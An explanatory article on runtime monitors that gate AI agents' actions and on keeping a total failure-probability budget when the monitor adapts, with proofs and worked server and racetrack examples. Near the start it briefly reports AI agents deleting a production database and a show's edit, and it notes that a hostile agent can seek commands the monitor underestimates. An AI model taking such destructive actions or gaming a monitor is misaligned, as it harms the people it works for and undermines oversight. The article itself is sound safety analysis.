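# Can an AI monitor change its risk budget as it goes and still bound the total chance of failure?

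## What does it mean to bound an AI agent's total chance of failure?

A runtime monitor is software that sits between an AI agent and the system the agent acts on. The agent, now usually a program built around a language model, works through a task by taking one action at a time and reading the result. The monitor checks each proposed action before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with a safer one. Much of the literature calls such a monitor a shield.

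The first shields were designed for absolute safety, meaning that a bad state must never occur. That standard is often too strict to be useful. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that such a shield blocks every action that has any chance of later leading to a bad state, so it may block most actions. Designers therefore accept some risk and try to cap it. The cap is easy to state, but it can easily fail to hold, especially when the monitor revises after each step how much risk it will still allow.

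### A job on a server

Suppose a company gives an agent a long maintenance job on a server. The agent has to update packages, clear out old logs, move a database to a new disk and restart the services that use it. It proposes commands one at a time, and the monitor sees each command before it runs. One command together with the state of the server afterwards makes up one transition, or step. Failure is the first moment at which the server enters a state that the company meant it never to enter; here, the permanent loss of customer data. The monitor also has a fallback, the safest behaviour available to it, which in this case is to halt the job, switch the database to read-only and call an administrator. The company will accept a 5% probability of failure for the whole job. That figure is the risk budget, written δ. (It is a generous one for a production database, but it keeps the arithmetic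 readable.)

In one such loss, an AI agent deleted a production database at PocketOS, the company Jer Crane founded, and three months of customer data vanished in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). Another agent, which had access to a production server, reportedly wiped a finished season of a TV show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

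An agent can cause a failure with a single catastrophic command, or through small risks that accumulate over many commands that each look acceptable. If every command carries an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 commands is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that total at 5%, each command could carry a risk of only about 0.05%, roughly a twentieth of the original 1%.

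### Four promises that sound alike

People who say that a monitor "keeps risk below 5%" can mean at least four things.

| Promise | What it says about the server job |
|---|---|
| Cap on the risk of each step | No command runs if its own risk is above a set figure |
| Cap on future risk as seen from now | At every moment, the risk that still lies ahead is at most 5% |
| Long-run average failure rate | Over a great many commands, about 5% go wrong |
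| Cap on any failure in the whole run | The probability that the job ever loses data is at most 5% |

A cap on each step is the easiest to enforce, but the 63% above shows that it can still allow a high chance of failure over the whole job. Heck and colleagues discuss a common type of monitor with this weakness, the δ-shield (the δ here is a tuning parameter, not a risk budget), which blocks an action if it raises the probability of reaching a bad state by more than a set factor. In their small example, the limit for the whole run is 10%. The shield allows one action in the first state and another in the second, but an agent that takes both exceeds the limit. Control engineers know the same problem. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, call a cap on the whole mission arguably more meaningful than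 a cap at each stage, but add that the stage-wise cap is easier to compute with.

A cap on future risk covers everything still to come, but it doesn't count risk already taken. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for language-model agents that uses this kind of cap. The monitor learns from past runs how likely the agent is to move from one kind of situation to another. It uses this to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe from its present situation onwards, and intervenes when that probability drops below a threshold. In household tasks, one setting of the monitor cut unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents kept about 80% of their task completion. The total risk can still exceed the cap, however. Suppose the server agent rewrites its plan after each command, and the monitor accepts any new plan whose remaining risk is at most 5%. If each plan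 puts its whole 5% into the next command, the chance of failure within ten commands is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though the remaining risk the monitor computes never goes above 5%.

The long-run average comes from a different tradition, online prediction. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) showed that a forecaster who loosens or tightens a tolerance after each hit or miss will miss at the intended frequency over long stretches, whatever process produces the data. People still work on this guarantee. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how many additional errors result from requiring it for every possible data sequence. A forecaster can survive a miss, but the server can't. A 5% failure rate over 1,000 commands means 50 losses of data, and the company had only one database.

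Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, make this objection using the example of a hospital that runs a clinical question-answering model under a contractual error limit. A cluster of bad answers in the first weeks breaches the contract, and in their words "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred". Their method controls the share of bad answers among those released, and with high probability it does so at every moment at once, not only in the long run. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid because it holds however often one checks the results and whenever one stops. But an anytime-valid limit of 5% on the share of bad answers still permits many individual failures.

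The remaining option, which "the bound" refers to from here on, is that the probability of any failure between the first command and the last is at most δ. If the company ran the same job on a thousand servers, it should expect no more than about fifty to lose data.

### History, and adding up risks that depend on each other

The risk of a command depends on what the monitor has observed. Suppose the agent tests the latest backup just before moving the database, and the test passes 90% of the time. The move has a 0.5% chance of permanently losing data if the test passes and a 10% chance if it fails. Before anyone has seen the result, the risk of the move is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%. Once the result is in, that number should be replaced by a conditional probability, the probability of failure given what the monitor has observed.

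The history is everything observed up to a given moment (mathematicians call the growing record a filtration). The true risk of an action is its probability of leading to failure given the history at the time the agent takes it. The monitor has only an estimate of this probability, which may be wrong, but we can assume for now that it is right.

The backup test also shows why an adaptive monitor is useful. If the monitor allows the move after a pass and switches to the fallback after a fail, the risk drops from 1.45% to 0.45%, provided the fallback is safe. Sometimes the monitor has to consider the history. In the example from Heck and colleagues, it may allow a certain action in the second state only if the agent got there by the safer of two routes, because on the other route the agent has already used up its risk budget.

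The calculation that gave 63% assumed that the risks at each step are independent, and there is little reason to expect that of an agent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length, which is what independent and equal step risks would produce. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the usual data, success rates plotted against task length, cannot show whether the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Zhao then tested two open models directly. In all four experiments, asking a model for twice as many steps lowered its accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task.

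*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports something similar from 23,392 episodes with ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If steps were independent, it would succeed on about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22%. The paper takes this kind of shortfall, together with a rise in early failures on longer tasks, as a sign that an agent's errors are positively correlated. Correlation alone can't explain the shortfall, because if step risks stay the same and failures cluster in the same runs, fewer runs fail. Zhao's reading, that the early steps themselves become riskier in a longer task, is more likely. Both studies count ordinary mistakes rather than destroyed databases, but they give enough reason not to base a safety bound on multiplying equal, independent risks.

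The union bound avoids the problem. It says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots + P(A_n).$$

The union bound holds because a run in which two things go wrong counts once on the left and twice on the right. This is true however the events are related. Suppose again that each of 100 steps goes wrong in 1% of all runs. If all the failures fall in the same runs, 1% of runs fail. If the failures are independent, about 63% of runs fail. If no two failures ever fall in the same run, 100% of runs fail, and the union bound is exact. So without knowing how the failures are related, 100% is the lowest upper bound we can give.

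The inequality can also be used to divide a risk budget among commands. If each of the 100 commands is allowed a risk of 0.05%, the total cannot exceed 5%. For a job with no known end, the shares can shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the example of a share for step t proportional to 1/(t+1)², counting from t = 0. With a budget of 5%, the first command gets about 3%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34% and the hundredth about 0.0003%.

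Wang and Gros point out that as a mission gets longer, the recipe requires safety at each stage so close to 100% that it practically bans risk. With 10,000 commands, an equal share of the 5% is 0.0005%. The recipe also requires the shares to be fixed before the job starts. A monitor that revises its allowances can't fix them in advance, because what it permits at the fiftieth command depends on what happened during the first forty-nine. Tracking a quantity that depends on what has already happened requires the mathematics of gambling.

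### Fair games and Ville's inequality

A gambler with 100 chips stakes 50 on a fair coin. Afterwards the gambler holds 150 or 50, on average 100. The next stake may depend on what happened: everything after a loss, say, and only 10 chips after a win. It makes no difference to the average. From 50 chips the expected next holding is 50, and from 150 it is 150. A quantity whose expected next value, given the history, always equals its present value is a martingale. If the expected next value is never above the present one, the quantity is a supermartingale. Roulette gives the standard case. Red comes up on 18 of the 37 numbers of a European wheel, so a gambler who puts 50 of 100 chips on red expects to hold about 98.6 after the spin. With M for the quantity and H for the history up to step t, the two definitions are

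$$E[M_{t+1} \mid H_t] = M_t \quad\text{(martingale)}, \qquad E[M_{t+1} \mid H_t] \le M_t \quad\text{(supermartingale)}.$$

The risk of data loss in the server job is a martingale. Before the backup test, the probability that the move would lose data was 1.45%. After the test it was either 0.5% or 10%, and the average of those two, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 1.45%. The same holds in general, and Wang and Gros prove a version of it for their missions. Under a fixed plan, the remaining safety stays constant on average, though a particular run may fall well below the level promised at the start. A job can therefore meet its 5% bound and still sometimes face a 10% risk partway through, because the bound applies to the total probability of failure across all the ways the job might go, including those in which the risk rises.

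The word "martingale" comes from gambling. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe "martingaling" as stopping when ahead and raising the stakes when behind, and note that it often succeeds for a while. Suppose a gambler brings 63 chips, stakes 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after every loss (2, 4, 8, 16, 32) and stops after the first win. The gambler leaves with 64 chips in 63 cases out of 64 and loses all 63 chips in the other. The average is still 63 because the coin is fair. A monitor that adapts to its history is in a similar position, so a long record of jobs without damage is weak evidence that its rule for adapting is sound.

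There is nevertheless a firm limit on how far a gambler can get. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if a supermartingale M starts at 1 and never goes negative, then for any α between 0 and 1

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at some time } t) \le \alpha.$$

A gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times their starting capital, no matter how they bet or how long they play.

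The proof takes a few lines. Let τ be the first time at which M reaches 1/α, and freeze M from then on, as if the gambler left the table. The frozen quantity is still a supermartingale, since before τ it moves as M does and after τ it does not move at all. So at any fixed time N its expected value is at most 1. In the runs that have crossed by time N, the frozen value is at least 1/α, and in all others it is at least 0. Therefore

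$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\tau \le N) \;\le\; E[M_{\min(\tau,N)}] \;\le\; 1,$$

which gives P(τ ≤ N) ≤ α. As N was arbitrary, the same limit holds for crossing at any time whatever.

Without the ban on negative values, a few runs with enormous debts could offset a great many that cross the threshold. The stake also has to depend only on what the gambler has already seen, or the expected value could rise. Even when these conditions hold, the inequality can be loose. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) accounts for all the slack and gives an example in which M starts at 1 and moves once, to 4 with probability 0.1, to 1 with probability 0.3 or to 0 with probability 0.6. Ville's inequality puts the chance of reaching 3 at no more than one third, but the actual chance is 10%. Part of the gap arises because M jumps past 3 to 4, part because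 the game is unfavourable (the average after the move is 0.7), and part because some runs end with value left over without having reached the threshold. The doubling gambler leaves no slack, because the chance of growing 63 chips to 64 equals the bound of 63/64.

Applying this to safety requires a nonnegative quantity that starts at δ or below, is at least 1 once failure has happened, and is never expected to rise. Applied to this quantity divided by δ, Ville's inequality implies that the original quantity ever reaches 1 with probability at most δ, so failure also has probability at most δ. Control theorists call such a quantity a barrier certificate when it is a function of the system's state. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions in this form. The budget itself can also serve as the quantity. In *Robust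 Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the monitor gives each possible next state its own budget, and the expected next budget, in the worst case the model allows, must not exceed the current one. The same pattern underlies the proof that subtracting each risk from the budget in advance preserves the bound, and the tests a monitor can use to gather evidence against its own estimates.

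### What a monitor may do with its budget after a step

Suppose the server job starts with a 5% risk budget, the monitor has set aside 1% for the database move, and the move has just finished without damage. The remaining budget, the part of the 5% that the monitor may still use, now depends on the monitor's rule.

The monitor may carry unused budget forward. If it found, before the move ran, that it needed to subtract only 0.5% because the backup test had passed, the other 0.5% stays available for later commands. Goodall and Belardinelli recommend something similar, because an equal share for every step is usually too cautious. They also warn against subtracting at each step the entire risk from that step to the end of the run, instead of only the immediate risk, because this counts the same future danger repeatedly.

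The monitor may restore budget it has already used after a move turns out well. Here it deducted 0.5% for the move, and the data are intact. Restoring that 0.5% would let the agent do more, but the good outcome alone does not show that doing so satisfies the supermartingale condition. That condition concerns what the monitor could expect on average before the move ran, with the bad outcome included.

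The monitor may instead divide the remaining risk budget differently. Perhaps it had planned for 80 more commands and the agent now needs only 20, or a single risky restart deserves most of what is left. Wang and Gros give a rule for revising a plan partway through. From the current state onwards, the new plan must be at least nearly as safe as the old plan would have been. Each revision must keep at least a set fraction of the old plan's safety, and these fractions multiply over the mission. If a job begins with a plan that is 97% safe and must end up at least 95% safe, the fractions for all its revisions must multiply to at least about 0.98. Each new plan is compared with the old plan's chance of staying safe from the server's current state, which may be well under 95% after a bad stretch.

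## Can the monitor adapt after every step if it charges each risk in advance?

Yes, the monitor can adapt after every step, as long as every charge is final. A charge is the amount the monitor deducts from the budget for an action before it sees the outcome. If every charge is at least the true risk of the action, and the charges in a single run can never total more than δ, then the probability of any failure in the run is at most δ. This holds even if the monitor bases each charge on everything that has happened so far.

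### The rule and its proof

When the agent proposes a command, the monitor works out a charge for it. If the remaining budget covers the charge, the monitor deducts it and runs the command. Otherwise, it refuses the command and switches to the fallback. The monitor does not refund the charge, however the command turns out. We assume for now that the fallback carries no risk and that any harm is visible immediately.

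Let B be the remaining budget, which starts at δ, and let F be 0 until failure happens and 1 from then on. Write c for the charge and r for the true risk of the next command, given the history H (which here includes the command the agent has just proposed). The quantity to watch is M = B + F. As long as nothing has failed, the next command lowers B by c for certain and raises F from 0 to 1 with probability r. So

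$$E[M_{t+1} \mid H_t] = B_t - c_{t+1} + r_{t+1} \le B_t = M_t.$$

After a failure F stays at 1 and B cannot rise, so M cannot rise either. M is therefore a supermartingale. It starts at δ, it never goes negative because the monitor cannot overspend, and it is at least 1 once failure has happened. Ville's inequality then gives the bound, but there is an even shorter way to it. For any number of steps N,

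$$P(\text{failure by step } N) = E[F_N] = E[M_N] - E[B_N] \le \delta - E[B_N] \le \delta.$$

Because N was arbitrary, the bound holds for the whole run, however long it lasts. The calculation also shows that the chance of failure is below δ by at least the average budget left at the end.

The proof makes no assumption about how the agent picks its commands, so it holds even if the agent is careless or hostile and knows exactly how much budget is left. But the guarantee requires charges that are high enough, and a hostile agent makes these harder to set because it can look for commands whose risk the monitor underestimates.

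A monitor that adapts must charge each step's risk given the history, whereas the union bound with fixed shares needed only the average risk. Before the result of the backup test was known, the database move had an average risk of 1.45%. Suppose the monitor charges 1.45% whatever the result. If the test fails, the agent makes the move at a true risk of 10% and uses the remaining 3.55% of the budget on other commands. If the test passes, it skips the move and uses the whole 5% on other commands. The total chance of failure is then about 5.8%, which is over the 5% budget.

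*Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression* (2026) describes a related difficulty in a system that compresses a language model's cache while the model generates text. Earlier compression affects later queries, a dependence that "no union bound repairs". The first design allowed each compression event as long as a running statistical test found nothing wrong with the system's risk model. That rule doesn't limit the total risk. If the risk model correctly predicts a 0.01% chance of failure for each event, it passes the test, but the chance of at least one failure over 2,000 events is 18%. The corrected design tracks accumulated losses.

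Statisticians who test a long series of hypotheses budget their risk of error in much the same way. They accept a fixed probability of making even one false discovery, and each test uses up part of it. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) requires that the error level of each test depend only on earlier results. The budget can only fall, so the levels shrink towards zero and later tests can hardly detect anything, which *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls "alpha-death". Similarly, an agent that keeps taking risks ends up with only riskless commands available.

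*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents, with a budget for costs instead of probabilities. Its gate runs an action only if an upper bound on the action's cost fits within what is left of the budget. The guarantee holds with the probability that all the bounds are correct. If a designer used failure probabilities as the costs, the total chance of failure would be at most the budget plus the chance that some bound is wrong, and that sum would have to fit within the 5%.

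### A run of the server job

The fallback in the server job probably isn't perfectly safe. Suppose it loses data in 0.5% of cases. The monitor may have to switch to the fallback after using up its risk budget, so it must reserve that 0.5% before the first command runs. Otherwise it could use the full 5% on commands and then switch to the fallback, bringing the total chance of failure to nearly 5.5%.

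The rest of the run might go like this.

| Item | Planned charge | Actual charge | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve for the fallback | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Update packages | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Clear old logs | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Test the backup (it passes) | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Move the database | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Restart the services | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Compact the database | not planned | 2.2% | 0.3% |

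Without the 0.5% that it saved on the move, the monitor could not have allowed the last command, because it would have had 2.0% left and the command requires 2.2%. The monitor can safely carry that 0.5% forward because it never charged it, but taking back the 0.5% that it did charge would break the bound.

If the backup test had failed, the monitor would have had to charge 10% for the move. It would have refused the move and gone to the fallback, and the job would have ended with a total charge of 1%, including the reserve. If the test passes, the job finishes with a total charge of 4.2% and doesn't use the reserve. The test passes nine times out of ten, so the average total charge is at most 0.9 × 4.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 3.88%. The chance that this job loses data is also at most 3.88%, which is more than a percentage point below the monitor's limit, even though the monitor reacted to the test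 and allowed an unplanned command.

### Harm that shows up later

Some commands do their damage later. After the move, the agent may propose to delete the old copy of the database. The immediate risk is zero if the new copy is good. But the server then has one copy instead of two, so a disk fault that would have been recoverable could destroy the database.

A charge therefore has to cover eventual failure, which depends on what happens after the command. It is natural to assume that the fallback takes over immediately, because that is the only continuation the monitor can always enforce. Let V be the probability, given the history, that data will ever be lost if the fallback takes over now. The monitor reserves the initial value of V from δ and can spend the rest on commands. The charge for each command must be at least the expected increase in V from that command. For example, if V is 0.5%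 with two copies of the database and 1.7% with one, the charge for deleting the old copy must be at least 1.2 percentage points.

The proof hardly changes. V replaces F, since it also equals 1 once data are lost, and the new supermartingale is B + V, which starts at δ. When the monitor allows a command, B falls by at least as much as V rises on average. When the fallback acts, the monitor charges nothing and V stays constant on average, because V is defined as the risk of continuing with the fallback. The reserve therefore grows when the server enters a state that is harder to leave safely, and the monitor has to know by how much.

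Goodall and Belardinelli use the same measure of risk in RECREG, but they limit an action's whole eventual risk, not just the increase. Before the run, the designer fixes a limit for each step, and these limits add up to no more than the risk budget, ε. At each step, the monitor computes the probability of eventual failure if the agent's action runs and the fallback takes over afterwards. It allows the action if that probability is below the step's limit and otherwise lets the fallback choose. They prove that if the fallback on its own would fail with probability below ε, the total chance of failure is at most ε, whatever the agent proposes.

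The theorem isn't quite right as stated, because its proof adds up the limits for the steps at which the agent acted but leaves out the fallback's risk at the steps where the monitor refused. Suppose a job has two steps, a budget of 5% and a limit of 2.5% for each step. At the first step, every available action, including the fallback's, has a 4.9% chance of failure. The monitor refuses the agent's action, so the fallback acts and takes the 4.9% risk. At the second step, the fallback would be safe, but the agent proposes an action with a 2.4% risk and the monitor allows it. All the conditions of the theorem hold, yet the total chance of failure is 1 − 0.951 × 0.976, or about 7.2%, which exceeds the 5% budget.

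The total chance of failure is instead bounded by the fallback's initial risk plus the sum of the step limits. In the example, the limits would have to sum to at most 0.1% to keep the total within 5%. If the fallback is practically riskless, as an emergency brake may be, its risk adds almost nothing to the bound.

In four small simulated environments, Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier monitor that divides the budget among the possible next states. Both monitors had each environment's exact transition probabilities.

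| Environment | Required safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| BridgeCrossing | 95% | 100% | 97.8% |
| ColourBombV2 | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| MiniPacman | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more reward in all four. Each monitor missed the required level once, but by no more than the figure's reported spread, so neither miss is good evidence of a broken bound. The results provide little evidence about the theorem in any case, because it assumes limits fixed in advance, while Goodall and Belardinelli recommend using a running budget adjusted for survival in practice. They also tried RECREG with a learned model of the environment on the Atari game Seaquest, where it scored higher than the comparison methods with few violations. Any guarantee there depends on the learned model's accuracy.

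### Multiplying instead of adding

Adding up charges slightly overstates the total risk, because the risk of a late command matters only in runs that have survived until then. The monitor can allow for this by multiplying survival probabilities. Instead of requiring the charges to sum to at most δ, it requires

$$(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_n) \ge 1-\delta$$

on every possible path. (Assume again that harm shows at once and that the product includes a factor for the fallback if the monitor uses it.)

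To prove this works, let S be 0 if the run has failed and otherwise 1 divided by the product so far. S starts at 1. If the run has not yet failed, it survives the next command with probability 1 − r, which is at least 1 − c. If it does survive, S is multiplied by 1/(1 − c). The expected value of S therefore never falls, so it stays at least 1. But the product is at least 1 − δ in every run, so S is at most 1/(1 − δ) in runs that survive, and it is 0 in runs that fail. Its expected value can then be at least 1 only if the probability of survival is at least 1 − δ.

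Multiplying gains little over adding when the budget is small. With δ = 5% and charges of 1%, adding allows five actions. Multiplying also allows five, because 0.99⁵ is 95.1% and 0.99⁶ is only 94.1%. With δ = 50% and charges of 10%, adding allows five actions and multiplying allows six, since 0.9⁶ is 53%. However small the charges are, they can sum to no more than −ln(1 − δ), which is 5.13% for a budget of 5% and 69% for a budget of 50%. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, make the same point about adding up risks in path planning. If the risks are independent and the limit is 1%, the true chance of failure is still about 0.99%.

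The same variant can be written as a running budget. If the monitor charges 1% to a budget of 5% and the run survives, the remaining budget is (5% − 1%)/0.99, or about 4.04%, instead of 4%. The monitor can add no more than this extra 0.04 percentage points for the run's survival.

Multiplying the steps' survival probabilities requires a limit on each step's risk given that nothing has failed so far. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that this is a stronger requirement than a limit on each step's average risk, and that split conformal prediction, a standard statistical method for setting such limits, does not automatically meet it. A monitor that adapts must already meet this requirement, because its charges must cover each step's risk given the whole history. When the requirement holds, splitting a fixed total evenly gives the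 highest guaranteed chance of survival. Two charges of 5% guarantee 90.25%, while charges of 9% and 1% guarantee 90.09%. This small gain is a poor reason to split the budget evenly if one step needs far more risk than the other.

### Spending the budget on information

A monitor can also charge its budget for the chance that it is wrong about the world. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a train that has to stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. An expert first proves that a certain braking rule is safe if the monitor has a correct upper limit on the push the slope gives the train. As long as the limit is correct, the actions the monitor allows carry no risk. At first the limit is very cautious, so the train has to brake early. The monitor can use noisy measurements to tighten the limit, but each new limit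 has some chance of being wrong, and the monitor charges that chance to the budget.

Suppose the train measured the push at position xᵢ and got the value ωᵢ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the push changes by at most k per metre, then at position x

$$f(x) \le \omega_i + k|x - x_i| + \sigma z_\varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − ε, where z is the number of standard deviations that Gaussian noise exceeds with probability ε. Averaging n measurements divides the noise margin by √n, but it brings in measurements from farther away, for which the middle term is larger. A smaller charge means a wider margin, but not by much. With ε at one in a hundred million z is about 5.6, and at one in a billion it is about 6.0, so a charge ten times smaller widens the noise margin by only 7%. This is why the method can work with budgets far below the 5% of the server job.

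The monitor keeps track of its remaining budget, its current limits and its unused measurements from step to step. Before it computes a new limit, it checks that the budget covers ε and deducts ε. If the new limit is no tighter than the old one, the monitor keeps the old one but doesn't return ε to the budget. The component that decides how much of the budget to spend can see which measurements exist but not their values, because otherwise it could look at several and use the most convenient. The monitor also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because by then the state of the train may depend on the measurement's value.

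Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the initial budget. When the budget is gone, the train keeps its current limits and continues running under the same guarantee. The server agent is worse off because every risky command needs a new charge.

The tests used simulated trains, a robot looking for a bridge at night and an aircraft avoiding another. The train that stayed on one track had a total risk budget of 0.1%. In the other tests, the budget was one in ten million per episode, and the agent learned when to use it.

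| Task | Average return without a monitor | With the adaptive monitor | With a monitor that never updates its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Without a monitor, the agents crashed between about 94 and 987 times in training, depending on the task. With either the rigid or the adaptive monitor, they never crashed. The returns are more informative than the crash counts, because they show that an adaptive monitor can recover most of the return that a rigid one loses. The crash counts don't distinguish the two monitors, and a test of this size could not tell a failure rate of one in ten million from one in a hundred thousand. Evidence that the rate is that low has to come from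 the proof, which assumes that the model of the train and the distribution of the noise are right.

### Dividing the budget before the run

The theorem doesn't specify how to divide the budget. The obvious even split of a 5% budget over 1,000 steps allows each step a risk of only 0.005%, so each step has to be 99.995% safe. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating and regulating AI risk over time, also splits the budget evenly over three components of risk, which leaves 0.0017% for each component at each step. *CENTRY* calls this split easy to implement but not necessarily efficient. It also subtracts the possible error of the risk estimates from each share, so if the estimates can be off by more than 0.0017 percentage points, no step is allowed.

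Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, proposed a better method, which they call risk allocation. They explain it with the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1% for the whole race. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver saves the risk for the corners.

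Their algorithm finds such a division in rounds. It starts with the even split and plans the best route that stays within every share. At some steps, the route uses less risk than the step's share allows. The algorithm lowers those shares part of the way towards the risk actually used, and divides the freed risk equally among the steps where the limit constrained the route. Then it plans again. The result never gets worse from one round to the next, but the algorithm may not reach the best possible division.

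The effect can be large in a server job of 1,000 commands. Suppose 990 of the commands are routine and each carries a risk of only 0.001%. Lowering their shares from 0.005% to 0.001% frees 3.96%. Each of the ten difficult commands can then have about 0.4%, some eighty times its even share, while the total stays at 5%.

Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the floor of Monterey Bay, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it in 20 steps. The algorithm produced much better routes than an older, very cautious approximation and ran much faster than a method based on random samples. In later work on aircraft and spacecraft, Ono and colleagues also reserved part of the budget for the chance that a control reaches its physical limit, because their formula for the collision risk is not valid there. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020),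 in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, planned the approach of one spacecraft to another and gave every constraint a separate share of the risk budget at every time step. They judge a division by how closely the shares match the planned path's actual risk, since any excess is safety margin that could have been useful elsewhere.

All these methods divide the budget before the run. A monitor that charges each risk in advance can divide the remaining budget again after any step, as long as it keeps the reserve for the fallback and the new shares sum to no more than what is left.

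## Can risk that was survived be spent again?

If the monitor restores a charge because a command did no harm, the budget no longer bounds the total chance of failure. Suppose the server job has a 5% budget and the agent proposes a command with a true risk of 5%. The monitor charges the whole 5%, the command does no harm, and the monitor puts the 5% back. Over 20 such commands, the probability that the job loses data is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, although the budget never goes above 5%.

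Refunding the risk of a command that did no harm breaks the bound, because the bound covers every way the job might have gone, including those in which the command failed. Suppose a company accepts a 5% chance of losing data on each server, and 1,000 servers run the same job. The first 5% command destroys the data on about 50 of them, which is all the company agreed to accept. If the risk is refunded on the other 950 because their data are intact, a second such command destroys the data on about 48 of those. If the refunds continue, about 640 servers have lost data after 20 commands.

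The supermartingale argument fails at the same point. Recall that M is the remaining budget plus 1 if the run has failed. Before the first command M is 5%. Afterwards it is at least 1 with probability 5%, and with a refund it is 5% otherwise, so its expected value has risen to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%. To hold the average at 5%, the budget after a success would have to be zero. In general, a monitor that has a budget B and takes a risk r can have at most

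$$\frac{B-r}{1-r}$$

left if the run survives. This is the formula that turned a budget of 5% and a risk of 1% into 4.04%, and it allows hardly any refund when the budget is small.

A success is evidence about the true risk, so it can still reduce the risk the monitor counts for the next command. Suppose a type of command is either harmless or fails 10% of the time, and the monitor considers the two equally likely. It counts a 5% risk of failure against its budget for the first command. If that command succeeds, the chance that the type is dangerous falls from 50% to 47.4%, so the monitor can count 4.74% for the next one, but it still can't restore the first 5% to the budget.

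### A new plan with a fresh limit

A monitor can make the same mistake without explicitly returning survived risk to its budget. Controllers for vehicles and robots often plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first, and then plan again from the state they have reached. Engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control. If each new plan has to satisfy the same limit on future risk, it starts with a full budget.

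*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a racetrack with two sharp curves and a 10% limit on the chance of crashing. Taking the first curve at 100 mph carries a 10% risk, and so does taking the second at 90 mph. At 70 mph both are safe. The car starts with a plan to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph, which meets the limit. If it gets through the first curve, it plans again with a 10% limit and takes the second at 90 mph. Each plan met the limit when the car made it, but the total chance of a crash is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

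The excess can be much larger with more steps. Suppose a mission has 100 steps and a total risk limit of 1%, and the controller plans 10 steps ahead. A designer might allow each plan a risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the total for a tenth of the mission. But each plan may put its whole 0.1% into its first step, which is the only step the controller carries out. Over 100 steps, these risks add up to 10%. Huang and colleagues show that in the worst case the sum equals the limit multiplied by the number of steps in each plan.

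Before each action, the controller subtracts from a running budget both the action's collision risk and the risk of an emergency stop after it. If no plan fits the budget, the vehicle stops. This is safe but wasteful, because the controller subtracts the risk of an emergency stop at every step, even if the vehicle never makes one. If stopping always carried a 0.1% risk, twenty steps would take 2 percentage points from the budget for stops alone. Reserving the fallback's risk once, as in the server job, avoids this.

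Huang and colleagues also let a designer add a fixed amount to the budget at every step. This is valid because the bound on the total chance of failure also grows, to the initial budget plus all the additions. They used this version on a real truck driving among virtual obstacles, with an initial budget of 0.001% and an addition of 0.0001% per step. The truck replanned 20 times a second. If each replan counts as a step, even this small addition raises the bound by 7.2 percentage points over an hour of driving.

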